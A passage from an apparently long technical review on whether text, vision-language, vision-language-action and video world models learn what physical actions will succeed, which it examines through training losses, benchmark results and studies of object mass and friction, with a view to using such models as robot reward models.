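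They also used these directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the predictions from Google's Gemma-2-9B were 94%, 67% and 25%. The actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on sentence probability hardly changed, at 59%, 63% and 60%.

These results count against the claim that a model learns from text only what people tend to say. But the models were measured against human opinion, which can be wrong about what is possible. Nearly half the participants said it was impossible to go five days without sleep, although the American student Randy Gardner stayed awake for 11 days in the 1960s.

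### Judging one particular lift

Even a model that had learned all of general physics from text would need to be given the two kettles' weights to tell them apart. Chalmers's point about "this" applies here, because a text-only model has no information about the kettle on the counter except what someone or something reports.

The report can come from an instrument. If the kettle stands on a scale that reads 1.8 kg, software can write that weight into the language model's prompt. The model still receives only text, although the robot as a whole has a sense. So for robots, the defensible version of the view is that something must measure the scene, but the model that judges the action can receive the measurements as text.

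Contact is harder to report to a language model than mass is. A wrist sensor that records six forces and torques 1,000 times a second produces 12,000 numbers during a two-second lift. A summary such as "the grip slipped slightly" is shorter, but whoever wrote it has already done part of the judging for the model. A model that scores attempts afterwards at least has time to read the whole record, unlike a model controlling the hand.

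Researchers could test Chalmers's argument by training two large models of similar design on the same recorded lifts, including failures. One would receive the images and sensor signals directly, and the other a complete version in text. Both would then receive the same information about new pairs of actions, one that works and one that fails, and assign each action a reward. If Chalmers is right, the two models should give the working action the higher reward about equally often.

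A lasting advantage for the model with direct sensory input would be evidence against his view, especially if the advantage did not shrink as both models grew. The trend matters because his defenders could blame any single failure on a model that was too weak. It would not be evidence against his view if an ordinary vision-language model beat a text-only model that was given no description of the scene, because the two would have received different information.

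It is easier to test the stronger claim that the text people have already written is enough. Researchers could give an existing text-only model the measured mass, friction, contact forces and planned motion, and ask which of two actions will work. If capable models failed even when the measurements determined the answer, that would show ordinary text had not taught them to use the physics it describes. That result would not refute Chalmers's argument, but it would give developers good reason to train their reward models on something other than ordinary text.

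## The view that watching and acting will teach feasibility

The case for learning feasibility by watching and acting starts with the amount of video that already exists. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), from the video-generation company Runway, compares this video to the existing text that language models learned from. Runway says people film and upload more of everyday life each day than any laboratory could record through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely.

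Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, so it improves only what the loss measures. What a model learns about feasibility therefore depends on what its developers train it to predict.

| Model | Receives | Loss falls when | Returns | What the output says about feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | Images, instruction, joint positions | Its commands match the demonstrator's | Motor commands | Which action to take, with no verdict on whether it will work |
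| Embodied-reasoning model | Images or video, a question | Its answer matches the correct one | Text | Whether an attempt succeeded, if training covered such questions |
| Video world model | Current view, a proposed action | Its predicted view matches the recording | Future frames or vectors | What the proposed action would do |
| World-action model | Current view, instruction | Its video and commands both match | Video and commands | What should happen if the robot does as the model suggests |

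### Copying actions that worked

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, set the pattern for VLAs. Its developers started with a VLM trained on images and text from the web and wrote robot commands in the same form as words. They divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a number, so that a command became a short string of numbers for the arm's change in position, its rotation and the gripper. The loss is the one that language models use:

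L = −Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | o, c, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Here *o* is the camera image, *c* the instruction and *aᵢ* the *i*-th number in the demonstrator's command. The model, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns that number the probability p_θ. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. RT-2 continued to train on web images and text alongside the demonstrations, which let it act on objects that no demonstration had included. It succeeded in about 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1.

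Later VLAs produce smooth movements instead of numbered steps. In the design that *GR00T N1* (2025) describes, a VLM interprets the images and the instruction ten times a second, and a second network turns its output into motion. Developers train the second network by flow matching. They take a recorded sequence of commands *a*, blend it with random noise ε, and train the network to point from the noise towards the recording:

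a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

L = E ‖v_θ(a_τ, τ, o, c, q) − (a − ε)‖²

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the blend, *q* is the robot's current joint positions, and v_θ is the direction the network outputs. E is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. The robot generates a movement by starting from pure noise and following the network's directions in small steps. If people grasp mugs by either the handle or the rim, this method can produce either grasp, whereas a network that averaged the two would close the robot's fingers somewhere in between.

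The method has improved a lot since RT-2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the model of that name Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox lid, 75% at taking down a hanging mug and 52% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0%, 29% and 0% for an earlier model. These tasks involve sustained contact, so the results support the idea that robot data contains something ordinary text lacks.

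Imitation still does not produce a feasibility score. Suppose developers keep only successful demonstrations, as they often do. A perfectly trained VLA then learns P(*a* | success, *o*), which is how common an action is among the successes in a given scene. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(success | a, o) = P(a | success, o) × P(success | o) / P(a | o)

The denominator is the number of times people try the action, including attempts that nobody kept. For example, a dataset might contain 100 recordings of successful kettle lifts, 90 with a squeeze on the sides and 10 with a finger hooked under the handle. If operators tried the squeeze 180 times and the hook 10 times, the squeeze works half the time and the hook always works. If they tried the squeeze 90 times and the hook 20 times, the squeeze always works and the hook works half the time. The recordings would be the same in both cases,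 and a VLA trained on them would choose the squeeze nine times out of ten.

A defender can answer that a policy doesn't need to score actions if it reliably picks good ones, and that a policy that does so in unfamiliar rooms must have learned something about what works. A policy may also get information that no photograph contains. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes RoboTTT, an NVIDIA method that lets a policy draw on a history about a thousand times longer than earlier policies could. If that history includes a kettle sliding through the robot's fingers ten seconds ago, the policy has evidence about the kettle's weight. Turning that knowledge into a reward would still take some further training, because the imitation loss doesn't tie any of the model's outputs to success.

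### Learning to judge an attempt

Embodied-reasoning models can make that tie directly. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind lists as accepting text, images, video and audio, answers questions about what it receives. Developers typically train such models on questions with known answers, using the same loss as before:

L = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Now *x* is the video and the question, and *yᵢ* is the *i*-th word of the correct answer. If the video shows a peg stopping just short of its hole and the correct answer to "Did it work?" is "no", a model that assigns a high probability to "yes" has a high loss. With enough examples of both outcomes, p_θ("yes" | *x*) becomes an estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded, and a robot could use it as a reward.

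Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was the most accurate of the models they compared at detecting whether a task had succeeded, from both images and video. Its predecessor worked from still images. Video helps detect failures such as spills and slips, which a photograph of the final scene may not show.

They also tested two related abilities. In one test, the model placed each video frame in one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 20% if the bands were equally common. This figure doesn't show how far off the wrong answers were, which matters because a policy could probably learn from scores that are usually one band out, but not from scores that put a dropped kettle in the top band. In the other test, the model had to find the frame in which something important happened, such as the moment to stop pouring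 coffee. It scored 91.3%, with a mean error of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to pour nearly 50 ml of coffee at 50 ml a second.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of supervision helps robots. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, describes a test in which NVIDIA's new robot model GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy. Working alone, it completed 71% to 84% of attempts, depending on the toy. When a reasoning model planned the steps, checked progress and called other tools after a part fell, the success rate rose to 97% or 98%. Detecting failures presumably contributed to the improvement, but so did planning and recovery, and the test did not separate their effects.

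Google DeepMind used a similar division of labour in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where an embodied-reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved a humanoid's arms. The robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts. One failure in 25 attempts would give 96%, and with so few attempts the true failure rate could easily be several times higher than 4%.

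A model could learn by the same method to predict whether 15 N will be enough for a lift, but only if someone has run lifts at various forces and recorded the results for it to train on.

### Predicting what an action would do

A video world model can learn about forces and outcomes without human labels, because the recording shows what followed each command. A failed lift is therefore as useful for training as a successful one.

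V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, works this way in two stages. An encoder first learns from more than a million hours of internet video by filling in hidden regions, predicting compressed vectors instead of pixels. This spares it from having to forecast every leaf and shadow. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In simplified form, the predictor's loss is

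L = Σₜ ‖P_φ(z₁…ₜ, s₁…ₜ, a₁…ₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖₁

where *zₜ* is the encoded view at time *t*, *sₜ* the position of the arm and gripper, *aₜ* the commanded movement and P_φ the predictor, with parameters φ. The double bars with a subscript 1 add up the absolute differences between the predicted and the actual encoding.

To use the model, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into *z*_goal. The robot then looks for the sequence of movements *a* that minimises

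‖P_φ(zₜ, sₜ, a) − z_goal‖₁

The planner generates many random sequences of movements, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and generates new ones similar to them. After a few rounds, the robot carries out the first movement of the best sequence, and the planner repeats the process from a new observation. The distance between the predicted result and the goal has the form that a feasibility judgment needs, because it is computed for different actions in the same scene.

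Meta tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each figure is based on about 20 attempts, but the gaps are too large to be luck. V-JEPA 2 was weakest at grasping, succeeding in a quarter of attempts when the task was only to take hold of the box. It also took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

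The grasping result points to a general problem with these losses, which add up errors over the whole view. Whether a fingertip touches a box or stops two millimetres away changes very little of the image but determines whether the lift works. A model can therefore reach a low loss while being unreliable about the small region that success depends on.

Another difficulty is that most video comes without any record of the commands. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that Cosmos 3, a family of general world models, was trained on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples, so action samples make up less than 1% of the items.

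DreamDojo, a world model that NVIDIA researchers and their collaborators published in February 2026, works around the shortage by inferring actions. It learns from 44,000 hours of video that people filmed from their own point of view. A separate network compares successive frames and compresses the change into a small vector, called the latent action, which replaces the missing command. The world model learns to generate the next frames from the current ones and this vector. It then trains on a smaller amount of data from a particular robot to learn to respond to real commands. Its developers report that a faster version runs at about 11 frames a second. A person can use it to steer a simulated robot live, and developers can use it to test policies or compare plans.

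Latent actions may fail to teach feasibility, because the network computes them from frames that show the outcome. Suppose a person squeezes two kettles in the same way, and one rises while the other slips. The frames differ, so the latent actions can differ too, and one of them may in effect mean "kettle goes up". A world model that receives this vector can predict the rise without determining whether the squeeze was strong enough. DreamDojo keeps the vector small so that it captures mainly the motion of the hand, but only recordings with real commands force the model to predict the outcome from the attempt.

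Some developers predict the future without specifying an action at all. Perceptron's *Isaac 0.5*, the model card for a robot model with 36 billion parameters, gives this loss:

L_percept = E[ℓ(g_θ(o₁…ₜ), zₜ₊Δ)]

The network g_θ takes the observations *o* up to time *t* and predicts *zₜ₊Δ*, an encoding of what the robot will perceive a short time Δ later. The term ℓ measures the error. The same network also produces motor commands, so the forecast may well improve them. But the formula does not include a proposed action. It trains the network to predict what usually comes next, such as a kettle rising after a gripper closes on it.

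Runway offers evidence that world models are already accurate enough to stand in for real trials. When it ran robot policies inside its own world model, the results had a correlation of 0.95 with the results on real robots. This is useful for choosing between policies, but it is weaker evidence about feasibility, because the correlation can be high even if the model overestimates every policy's success rate. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the world model gives 60%, 75% and 90%, the correlation is 1, although the model has turned half of the worst policy's failures into successes.

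### Predicting the video and the action together

NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes world-action models from vision-language-action models (VLAs) by their starting point. A VLA begins as a model that describes images in words, while a world-action model begins as one that predicts how a scene will change. Supporters think starting from prediction prepares a model better for movement, because a video generator has already had to learn how cloth folds and liquids pour.

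DreamZero, which NVIDIA published in February 2026, shows the reasoning clearly. It generates future frames *v* and commands *a* together, from the past views *o* and the instruction *c*, and its developers split the joint probability into two parts:

p(v, a | o, c) = p(v | o, c) × p(a | v, o)

The first part is video prediction, which means predicting what should happen next, given a scene and an instruction. The second, called inverse dynamics, means finding the commands that would produce that video. Internet video can teach the first part, so robot data is needed mainly for the second. 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, uses a separate model for each part. One generates a video from a text instruction, and the other works out the movements, having learned from 400 hours of robot recordings that included random play.

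In DreamZero's tests on real robots, this approach performed more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new surroundings. Just 10 to 20 minutes of video of other robots or people doing a task, without any commands, raised performance on unseen tasks by over 40% in relative terms.

NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026. The model builds on DreamZero, as NVIDIA explains in *What Is a World Action Model?* Earlier GR00T models were vision-language-action models (VLAs), so NVIDIA has moved away from that approach. According to 易, the training data consisted of about 403,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore, 10,000 hours of people working with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots. In a controlled comparison, adding human video raised progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%.

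The best-known figures come from 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. With no demonstrations, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on average. Docca uses a more generous measure for the same test, reporting that the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. Those five amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, according to 易. The model probably already had most of what the tasks required, since so little data had such a large effect.

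It is less clear that predicting video was the reason. GR00T N1.7, a VLA, also benefited from human video. NVIDIA reported that its average task completion more than doubled as the video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Projects also tend to change the video model, the training data and the link between video and action at once. *OpenWAM*, an open framework from Stanford, holds the video model constant so that researchers can compare the links alone.

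Runway's Praxis-1 provides the most direct test of whether ordinary video is enough. Runway trained versions of the model from scratch on either web video or video of teleoperated robots, then fine-tuned both and measured how far from the target each one placed an object. The two sources worked equally well, with an average error of 16.1 cm for web video and 16.0 cm for robot video over 93 pairs of trials. But a test with errors that large might not detect a difference in the finer knowledge that grasping depends on.

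The full model has 27 billion parameters. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it completed 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks from NVIDIA, compared with 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8% for a small Cosmos 3 model and 28.0% for the VLA π0.5. With 1,200 attempts each, chance could account for the lead over FLUX 3 Action, but not for the lead over π0.5. After fine-tuning on a type of robot not in its training data, Praxis-1 scored 80.0% on another simulated benchmark, where that robot's original policy, RT-1, had scored 52.4%.

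A general-purpose model has scored higher still on RoboLab-120. 易 reports that NVIDIA researchers obtained 74.8% in October 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked through an agent framework and took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action. That is too slow for most real-time control, but a model that scores recorded attempts doesn't have to work in real time. So training on video and motion at scale may be necessary for fast robot control without being the best way to produce a good judge of recorded attempts.

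A more basic problem with using a world-action model as a judge is that the video it generates depends on the instruction, and an instruction describes success. Given the instruction to lift a kettle, the model generates a video of the kettle rising and then generates matching commands. DreamZero's developers observed that the robot generally did what the video showed, and that most of its failures started with a wrong video. A feasibility judgment needs p(*v* | *a*, *o*), the video that would follow from a given action whether or not the result matches the instruction. In principle the joint model also contains this distribution, since one can fix the commands and generate only the video. But training will have tested that use very little for actions that demonstrators avoid, such as squeezing a full kettle at 15 N.

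Cosmos Policy, which researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford published in January 2026, deals with this by predicting a third quantity. Besides commands and future images, it outputs a value, the reward it expects from the predicted situation onwards:

V = E[γᵏR]

*R* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, *k* is the number of steps left, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes quick successes worth more than slow ones. Apart from that discount, *V* is the same kind of estimate that SayCan used as an affordance function. The robot can propose several actions, predict the result and value of each, and carry out the best.

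Without this planning, Cosmos Policy averaged 98.5% on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, two simulated benchmarks. Planning added an average of 12.5 percentage points on two difficult tasks with real robot arms. Before using planning, the researchers had to train the model further on recordings of its own attempts, including failures. In a set of successful demonstrations, *R* is always 1, so a model can predict *V* perfectly by estimating how much time is left.

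### Telling consequences from familiar scenes

Most of these results are success rates. A policy can succeed by finding one good action per scene without representing what any other action would do, whereas a reward model also has to score bad actions.

A model may learn only which scenes usually end well. Suppose half of a robot's recorded attempts come from easy scenes, where 90% succeed, and half from hard ones, where 10% do. A model that predicts success from the scene alone will label every easy attempt a success and every hard one a failure, and it will be right 90% of the time. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, will be 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But it gives the same score to any two attempts in the same scene, so a policy trained on its scores would learn nothing about which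 action to take.

Human video can easily cause this confusion because it shows what works for human bodies. A person can lift a 1.8 kg kettle by squeezing its sides, and a model trained on thousands of such videos would learn that kettles rise when something grips them. GR00T 2 partly makes up for this with robot data. It learned to lay and wet filter paper in a laboratory funnel from human demonstrations alone, and succeeded 65% of the time. But 易 notes that a robot still needs general recordings of its own movements before such transfer works.

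To support this view fully, developers would have to show that predictions change when only the action changes. For the kettle, they could start from one photograph, specify a weight of 1.8 kg, and have the model predict the result of gripping it at 15 N and at 25 N. A model that predicts consequences should show the kettle slipping at 15 N and rising at 25 N. If they leave out the weight, and 1 kg kettles are as common as 1.8 kg ones, about half of the videos it generates at 15 N should show a slip. A model that shows the kettle rising every time has learned only what usually happens to kettles.

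V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos Policy come nearest to this standard, because planning helps only if the model ranks some actions correctly. But a planner needs only its first choice to be good, and it can replan after a mistake. A policy in training will try thousands of actions a planner would never choose, and the model must also identify which of those fail.

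## Whether images and robot demonstrations add physical knowledge

Developers usually build a vision-language model by training a finished text model further on images, and a VLA by training a vision-language model further on robot demonstrations. Researchers can therefore give a model the same test before and after each step to see what the new data added.

### The same text model with and without images

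For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Another asks whether people's elbows are above or below their hips when they stand with their hands behind their backs. The questions contain no pictures, so text-only models can answer them. Yang and colleagues gave them to 24 models, including four pairs that each consisted of a text model and a vision-language model built from it.

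| Text model → same model with image training | All questions | Touch questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 38.3% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 49.0% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 43.0% → 45.6% | 65.5% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.4% → 51.0% | 62.0% → 64.0% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.3% → 63.9% | 84.0% → 86.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. On average, image training added 2.32 percentage points.

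The touch questions are the closest to feasibility because they cover properties such as weight, hardness and stickiness. But there are only 100 of them, and every model except Vicuna, the weakest, answered just one to three more correctly. The result also depends on which text model serves as the baseline. Another version of Qwen2-7B, which its developers had tuned to follow instructions, scored 68% on touch. The vision-language model scored four points lower than that version, though two points higher than the original baseline.

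The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69% on the whole test, and people scored 86%. Most of the gap came from questions about rotated symbols, folded shapes and body positions. On the symbol questions, for example, Claude scored 45% and people 93%. But on the touch questions, Claude scored 90%, people 88% and the text-only Qwen-Max 84.5%. The best models were already about as good as people at saying which everyday things are heavy or rough, so images could have raised scores on those questions only slightly.

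Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 1,120 of the questions, and its score on the other 280 rose from 58% to 79%. This gain is far larger than the gain from image training in any of the four pairs, although the model may partly have learned the style of the questions. Similar training did not help three smaller Qwen2 models, which Yang and colleagues trained by a different method.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Comparisons of newer models measure things other than physical knowledge, and they show how hard it is to isolate the effect of images. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters scored 77.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, while the text model of the same size scored 69.1%. But a later text-only release scored 78.4%. The developers had evidently improved other parts of the training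 between releases, so the gap of almost nine points may not be due to images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, avoided this problem by intervening inside the models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, and took the direction *v* from one average to the other. While the model worked on a problem in words alone, they removed that direction from each internal vector *h*:

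h ← h − α(h·v)v

Here *v* has length 1, and α = 1 removes the whole component. Removing this direction from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together, lowered accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logic expressions by 5.6. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text model, lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points. Image training had therefore changed how Chameleon handled problems without images. In the Qwen family, the text model already relied on a similar direction, and image training strengthened it.

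A model can rely on such a direction without being good at the task. Chameleon-7B did no better than guessing on problems such as mental rotation and paper folding. The experiments tested spatial layout, which helps determine whether a peg fits a hole, but not mass or friction.

### Evidence that other kinds of experience help

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about images. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, such as how strongly people experience a thing by touch or through leg movements, and compared the answers with human ratings. On the visual scale, the correlation with human ratings was 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, and 0.76 for GPT-4, whose training included images. On the leg-movement scale, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. Across the 18 scales,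 GPT-4's improvement tended to be larger on scales that human ratings tie more closely to vision (a correlation of 0.77).

This pattern would be expected if images caused the improvement, but Xu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways OpenAI had not disclosed. GPT-3.5 also did particularly badly on the visual scale, so it had more room to improve there. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, cite estimates that GPT-4 has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.5. They considered GPT-4o a fairer comparison with GPT-4 because it was probably similar in size but also accepted audio and video. They found it no better grounded than GPT-4 on 3,611 words.

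Neither study tells us much about rewards. A model can know that people experience kettles by touch without knowing what a kettle weighs.

Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, tested physical experience more directly, with models that received no language. In their simulation, a random force pushed or threw one of 39 objects, and a model learned to predict where the object would go next. The researchers then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors to predict whether the object could roll, slide, bounce, stack, contain things or fit in a grasping hand. The classifier was often right, even for objects the model had never seen. It could also identify objects that stack or contain things, although no object in the simulation had stacked or contained anything.

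Much of this success came from the form of the input. The better models received the object's position as 3D coordinates and beat a model trained on ordinary video by 4 to 11 points. Even an untrained network with random weights did better with coordinates than the trained model did with video. Training on the coordinates often improved the results further, but not for every affordance.

The simulation also had no hand or robot, and the labels describe what a kind of object can usually do. When the researchers made a rolling object heavier, so that it travelled less far, the classifier's confidence that the object could roll fell, apparently because the model had linked rolling with travelling a long way. A reward based on this classifier might therefore be too low for a heavy ball, even if the ball rolls.

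### Why a robot's success rate does not settle the question

For VLAs, most of the evidence consists of success rates. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that these cannot show whether a VLA has any physical knowledge. They divide what a robot needs to know into two parts. The semantic context, z_sem, is what the objects are and what the instruction asks for. The physical context, z_phys, includes mass, friction and the shape of the contact. The vision-language model inside a VLA computes z_sem from the image and the instruction, but Chen and colleagues find nothing in current designs that obtains z_phys. They conclude that anyone who expects such a robot to cope with unfamiliar physical conditions is assuming that

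π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses action *a*. In other words, learning the kettle's weight would hardly change what the robot does.

This assumption can be harmless for a policy, since a robot that always squeezes kettles with 25 N of force will lift both. But a reward model also has to score weaker grips, so even a very reliable VLA might contain too little physical knowledge to make a good reward model.

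Chen and colleagues identify three things that a success rate leaves open:

- **Attribution:** A robot may succeed because it understood the instruction, because it handled the physics well or because the test resembled its training. A failure is just as ambiguous.
- **Source:** Physical skill could come from web data, from robot data or from the two together. Researchers usually call an object "new" if it does not appear in the robot data, although the underlying vision-language model may have seen many pictures of it.
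- **Representation:** Most benchmarks contain only instructions that the robot can carry out. They cannot reveal whether robot training has damaged the vision-language model's ability to recognise impossible ones.

Chen and colleagues use the example of RT-2, which found and approached the right objects but did not control how a pen rolled or allow for a banana's centre of mass. RT-2's developers concluded that the robot data had limited its physical skills. Chen and colleagues object that nobody had tested the alternative explanation, that semantic knowledge is not enough for physical action. The two explanations overlap more than Chen and colleagues suggest, since robot data is one possible source of the missing knowledge.

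### What a picture can reveal about weight

Chen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model trained on still images and text cannot encode mass or friction, no matter how large it is or how much data it receives. They reason that such data never show the results of actions, and that two objects can look the same but behave differently.

That is true of the two kettles, but it leaves open how much a model can learn about what such objects usually weigh. The variation in mass *m* among objects with appearance *o* splits into two parts:

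Var(m) = Var(E[m | o]) + E[Var(m | o)]

The first part is the variation between things that look different, and the second is the variation among things that look the same. Suppose a kitchen contains equal numbers of empty kettles (1 kg), full kettles (1.8 kg), empty mugs (0.3 kg) and full mugs (0.6 kg), and a camera can tell kettles from mugs but not full from empty. The average kettle weighs 1.4 kg and the average mug 0.45 kg. Appearance then accounts for 71% of the variance in mass, but none of the difference between a full kettle and an empty one. Training on more pictures could help a model account for at most that 71%.

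Image and text data also contain some information about mass. Product descriptions give weights, and people write about things being heavy. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xinnuo Xu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 only the names of two objects and asked which was heavier. It was right about 84% of the time on objects whose mass researchers had measured. Xu had no measurements to check answers about friction, which may be harder to learn because a thin film of water or grease can change it without changing the object's name.

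Some robot systems already make a first guess from an image and then correct it through contact. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) describes a simulated robot that uses a vision-language model to guess how a part moves, then revises the guess by touch. *PhysCaP* (2026) reports that vision-language models could not reliably infer hidden physical properties from images alone. Its robot instead measures mass and stiffness by handling the object, using its joint sensors and a standard gripper.

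Touch data can supply much of the physical information that images lack. In *ViTacPhys* (2026), a model that combined camera images with touch data from human demonstrations estimated mass with 87.5% accuracy and friction with 97.5% on new objects from familiar categories. A policy given these estimates grasped objects cleanly more often than a standard policy, by 12.5 points on familiar objects and 38.9 points on unfamiliar ones.

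### Changing the weight and leaving the picture alone

Chen and colleagues propose testing whether a VLA has physical knowledge by keeping the instruction and the kind of object the same while changing the physical conditions, so that success requires a different action. They also suggest using properties that people can name but a camera can't see. For example, a researcher could ask for "the heavier cup" and separately record semantic errors, such as choosing the wrong cup, and physical errors, such as dropping the cup.

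Xinnuo Xu ran a similar experiment on six VLAs in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark. In 13 tasks the container was sealed, so filling it didn't change the image, and only the instruction indicated that it was full. A milk carton, for instance, went from 31.7 g to 308.9 g, and the instruction described it as a "full carton of milk". In another 10 tasks the instruction stayed the same, but the robot could see coffee or soup in an open mug or bowl. The full containers weighed 8 to 25 times as much as the originals.

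Success fell for every model when the sealed containers were full, and for SmolVLA it fell from 71% to 12%. Most of the drop came from the wording of the instruction rather than the added weight. Xu included a control in which the instruction said "empty carton of milk" and the mass stayed at 31.7 g, and success fell nearly as much. Compared with this control, the extra mass reduced success by at most 8 percentage points for any model.

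Xu then examined the first ten movement commands after each grasp, because people lift heavier things more slowly. The measure was

R = (average difference between lifts of the original and the full container) / (average difference between repeated lifts of the same container)

An R of 1 means that the robot's lifts varied no more between weights than they did from one attempt to the next. Most values were close to 1. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction described a container as full (R = 1.38), but it slowed just as much when the instruction described it as empty. When the contents were visible, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted the heavier mug or bowl faster.

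None of the six VLAs adjusted its lift to the weight as a person would, but it is less clear whether they needed to. Chen and colleagues' test requires a change that makes the old action fail, and the old lift usually worked about as well on full sealed containers as on empty ones.

Throwing is a stricter test, because small differences in how an object leaves the gripper can make it miss. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyDEX*, had a simulated robot arm throw objects to places beyond its reach. They multiplied each object's mass by 0.5 to 2, moved its centre of mass by up to 15 mm along each axis and changed its friction by up to 20%, without changing its appearance. They trained three VLAs on successful throws. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, DynamicVLA in 0.2% and ForceVLA, which also uses a force sensor in the robot's wrist, in 2.4%.

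These figures mostly reflect failures to grasp the object, which the robots managed in only about 21% of attempts. Of the throws they made, 5.6% succeeded. Giving the models the true physical properties roughly doubled their success when they threw evenly weighted objects at a fixed target. This suggests that the models lacked both facts about the scene and physical knowledge, because they could use the facts but still missed most of the time. However, the doubling may rest on very few throws, since the three models had succeeded only 8 times in 150 attempts on that task with all the variation switched on.

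A policy can also succeed fairly often without information about how heavy the objects are. *RoboAda* (2026) reports that Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.8% of LIBERO episodes at the normal masses and in 58.0% when the objects looked the same but were 100 times as heavy. Going by the container masses that Xu gives, a 50 g mug would then weigh 5 kg. Success in more than half of these episodes is weak evidence that the policy has registered the weight. Adapting the policy while it ran, without retraining it, raised the success rate with the heavy objects to 76.5%, so the robot's own attempts contained useful information that the original policy had not used.

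Researchers have started to apply the same control to models that predict outcomes. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) describes a video benchmark in which some scenes differ only in the mass of one object, so the first frame is identical. A change in friction is harder to hide outside a simulator. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), a hidden weight shifted a real box's centre of mass, but changing the friction meant laying a cloth on the table, where it was visible on camera.

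Xinnuo Xu also looked for physical knowledge inside seven VLAs and the vision-language models they came from. Simple classifiers predicted which of two objects was heavier from the models' internal activations. After robot training, accuracy fell by 8 points when the classifiers used the activations for the object's name and rose by 8 points when they used those for the camera image. For fragility, accuracy fell by 10 points with the name and rose by 3 with the image. Robot training seems to have shifted this knowledge from words to images without adding much to the total. The classifiers were also learning how heavy each kind of object usually is, so even the improvement with images would not help to tell which of two identical-looking kettles is heavier.

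Xu suspects the demonstrations are the cause. Operators may use much the same motion for different objects, and the recordings mainly show whether the task succeeded. If an operator lifts a full carton and an empty one in the same way and both lifts work, a model can copy the operator without learning the difference between the cartons.

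## Whether video world models predict failure when an action should fail

Suppose a robot grips the full 1.8 kg kettle with 15 N per finger, which is too little force to lift it. A video world model wrongly predicts that the fingers will close, the arm will follow its commanded path and the kettle will rise smoothly. Someone checking the video for broken physics would miss the error, because an empty kettle would rise the same way. They would also miss it if they only checked whether the arm followed its commands.

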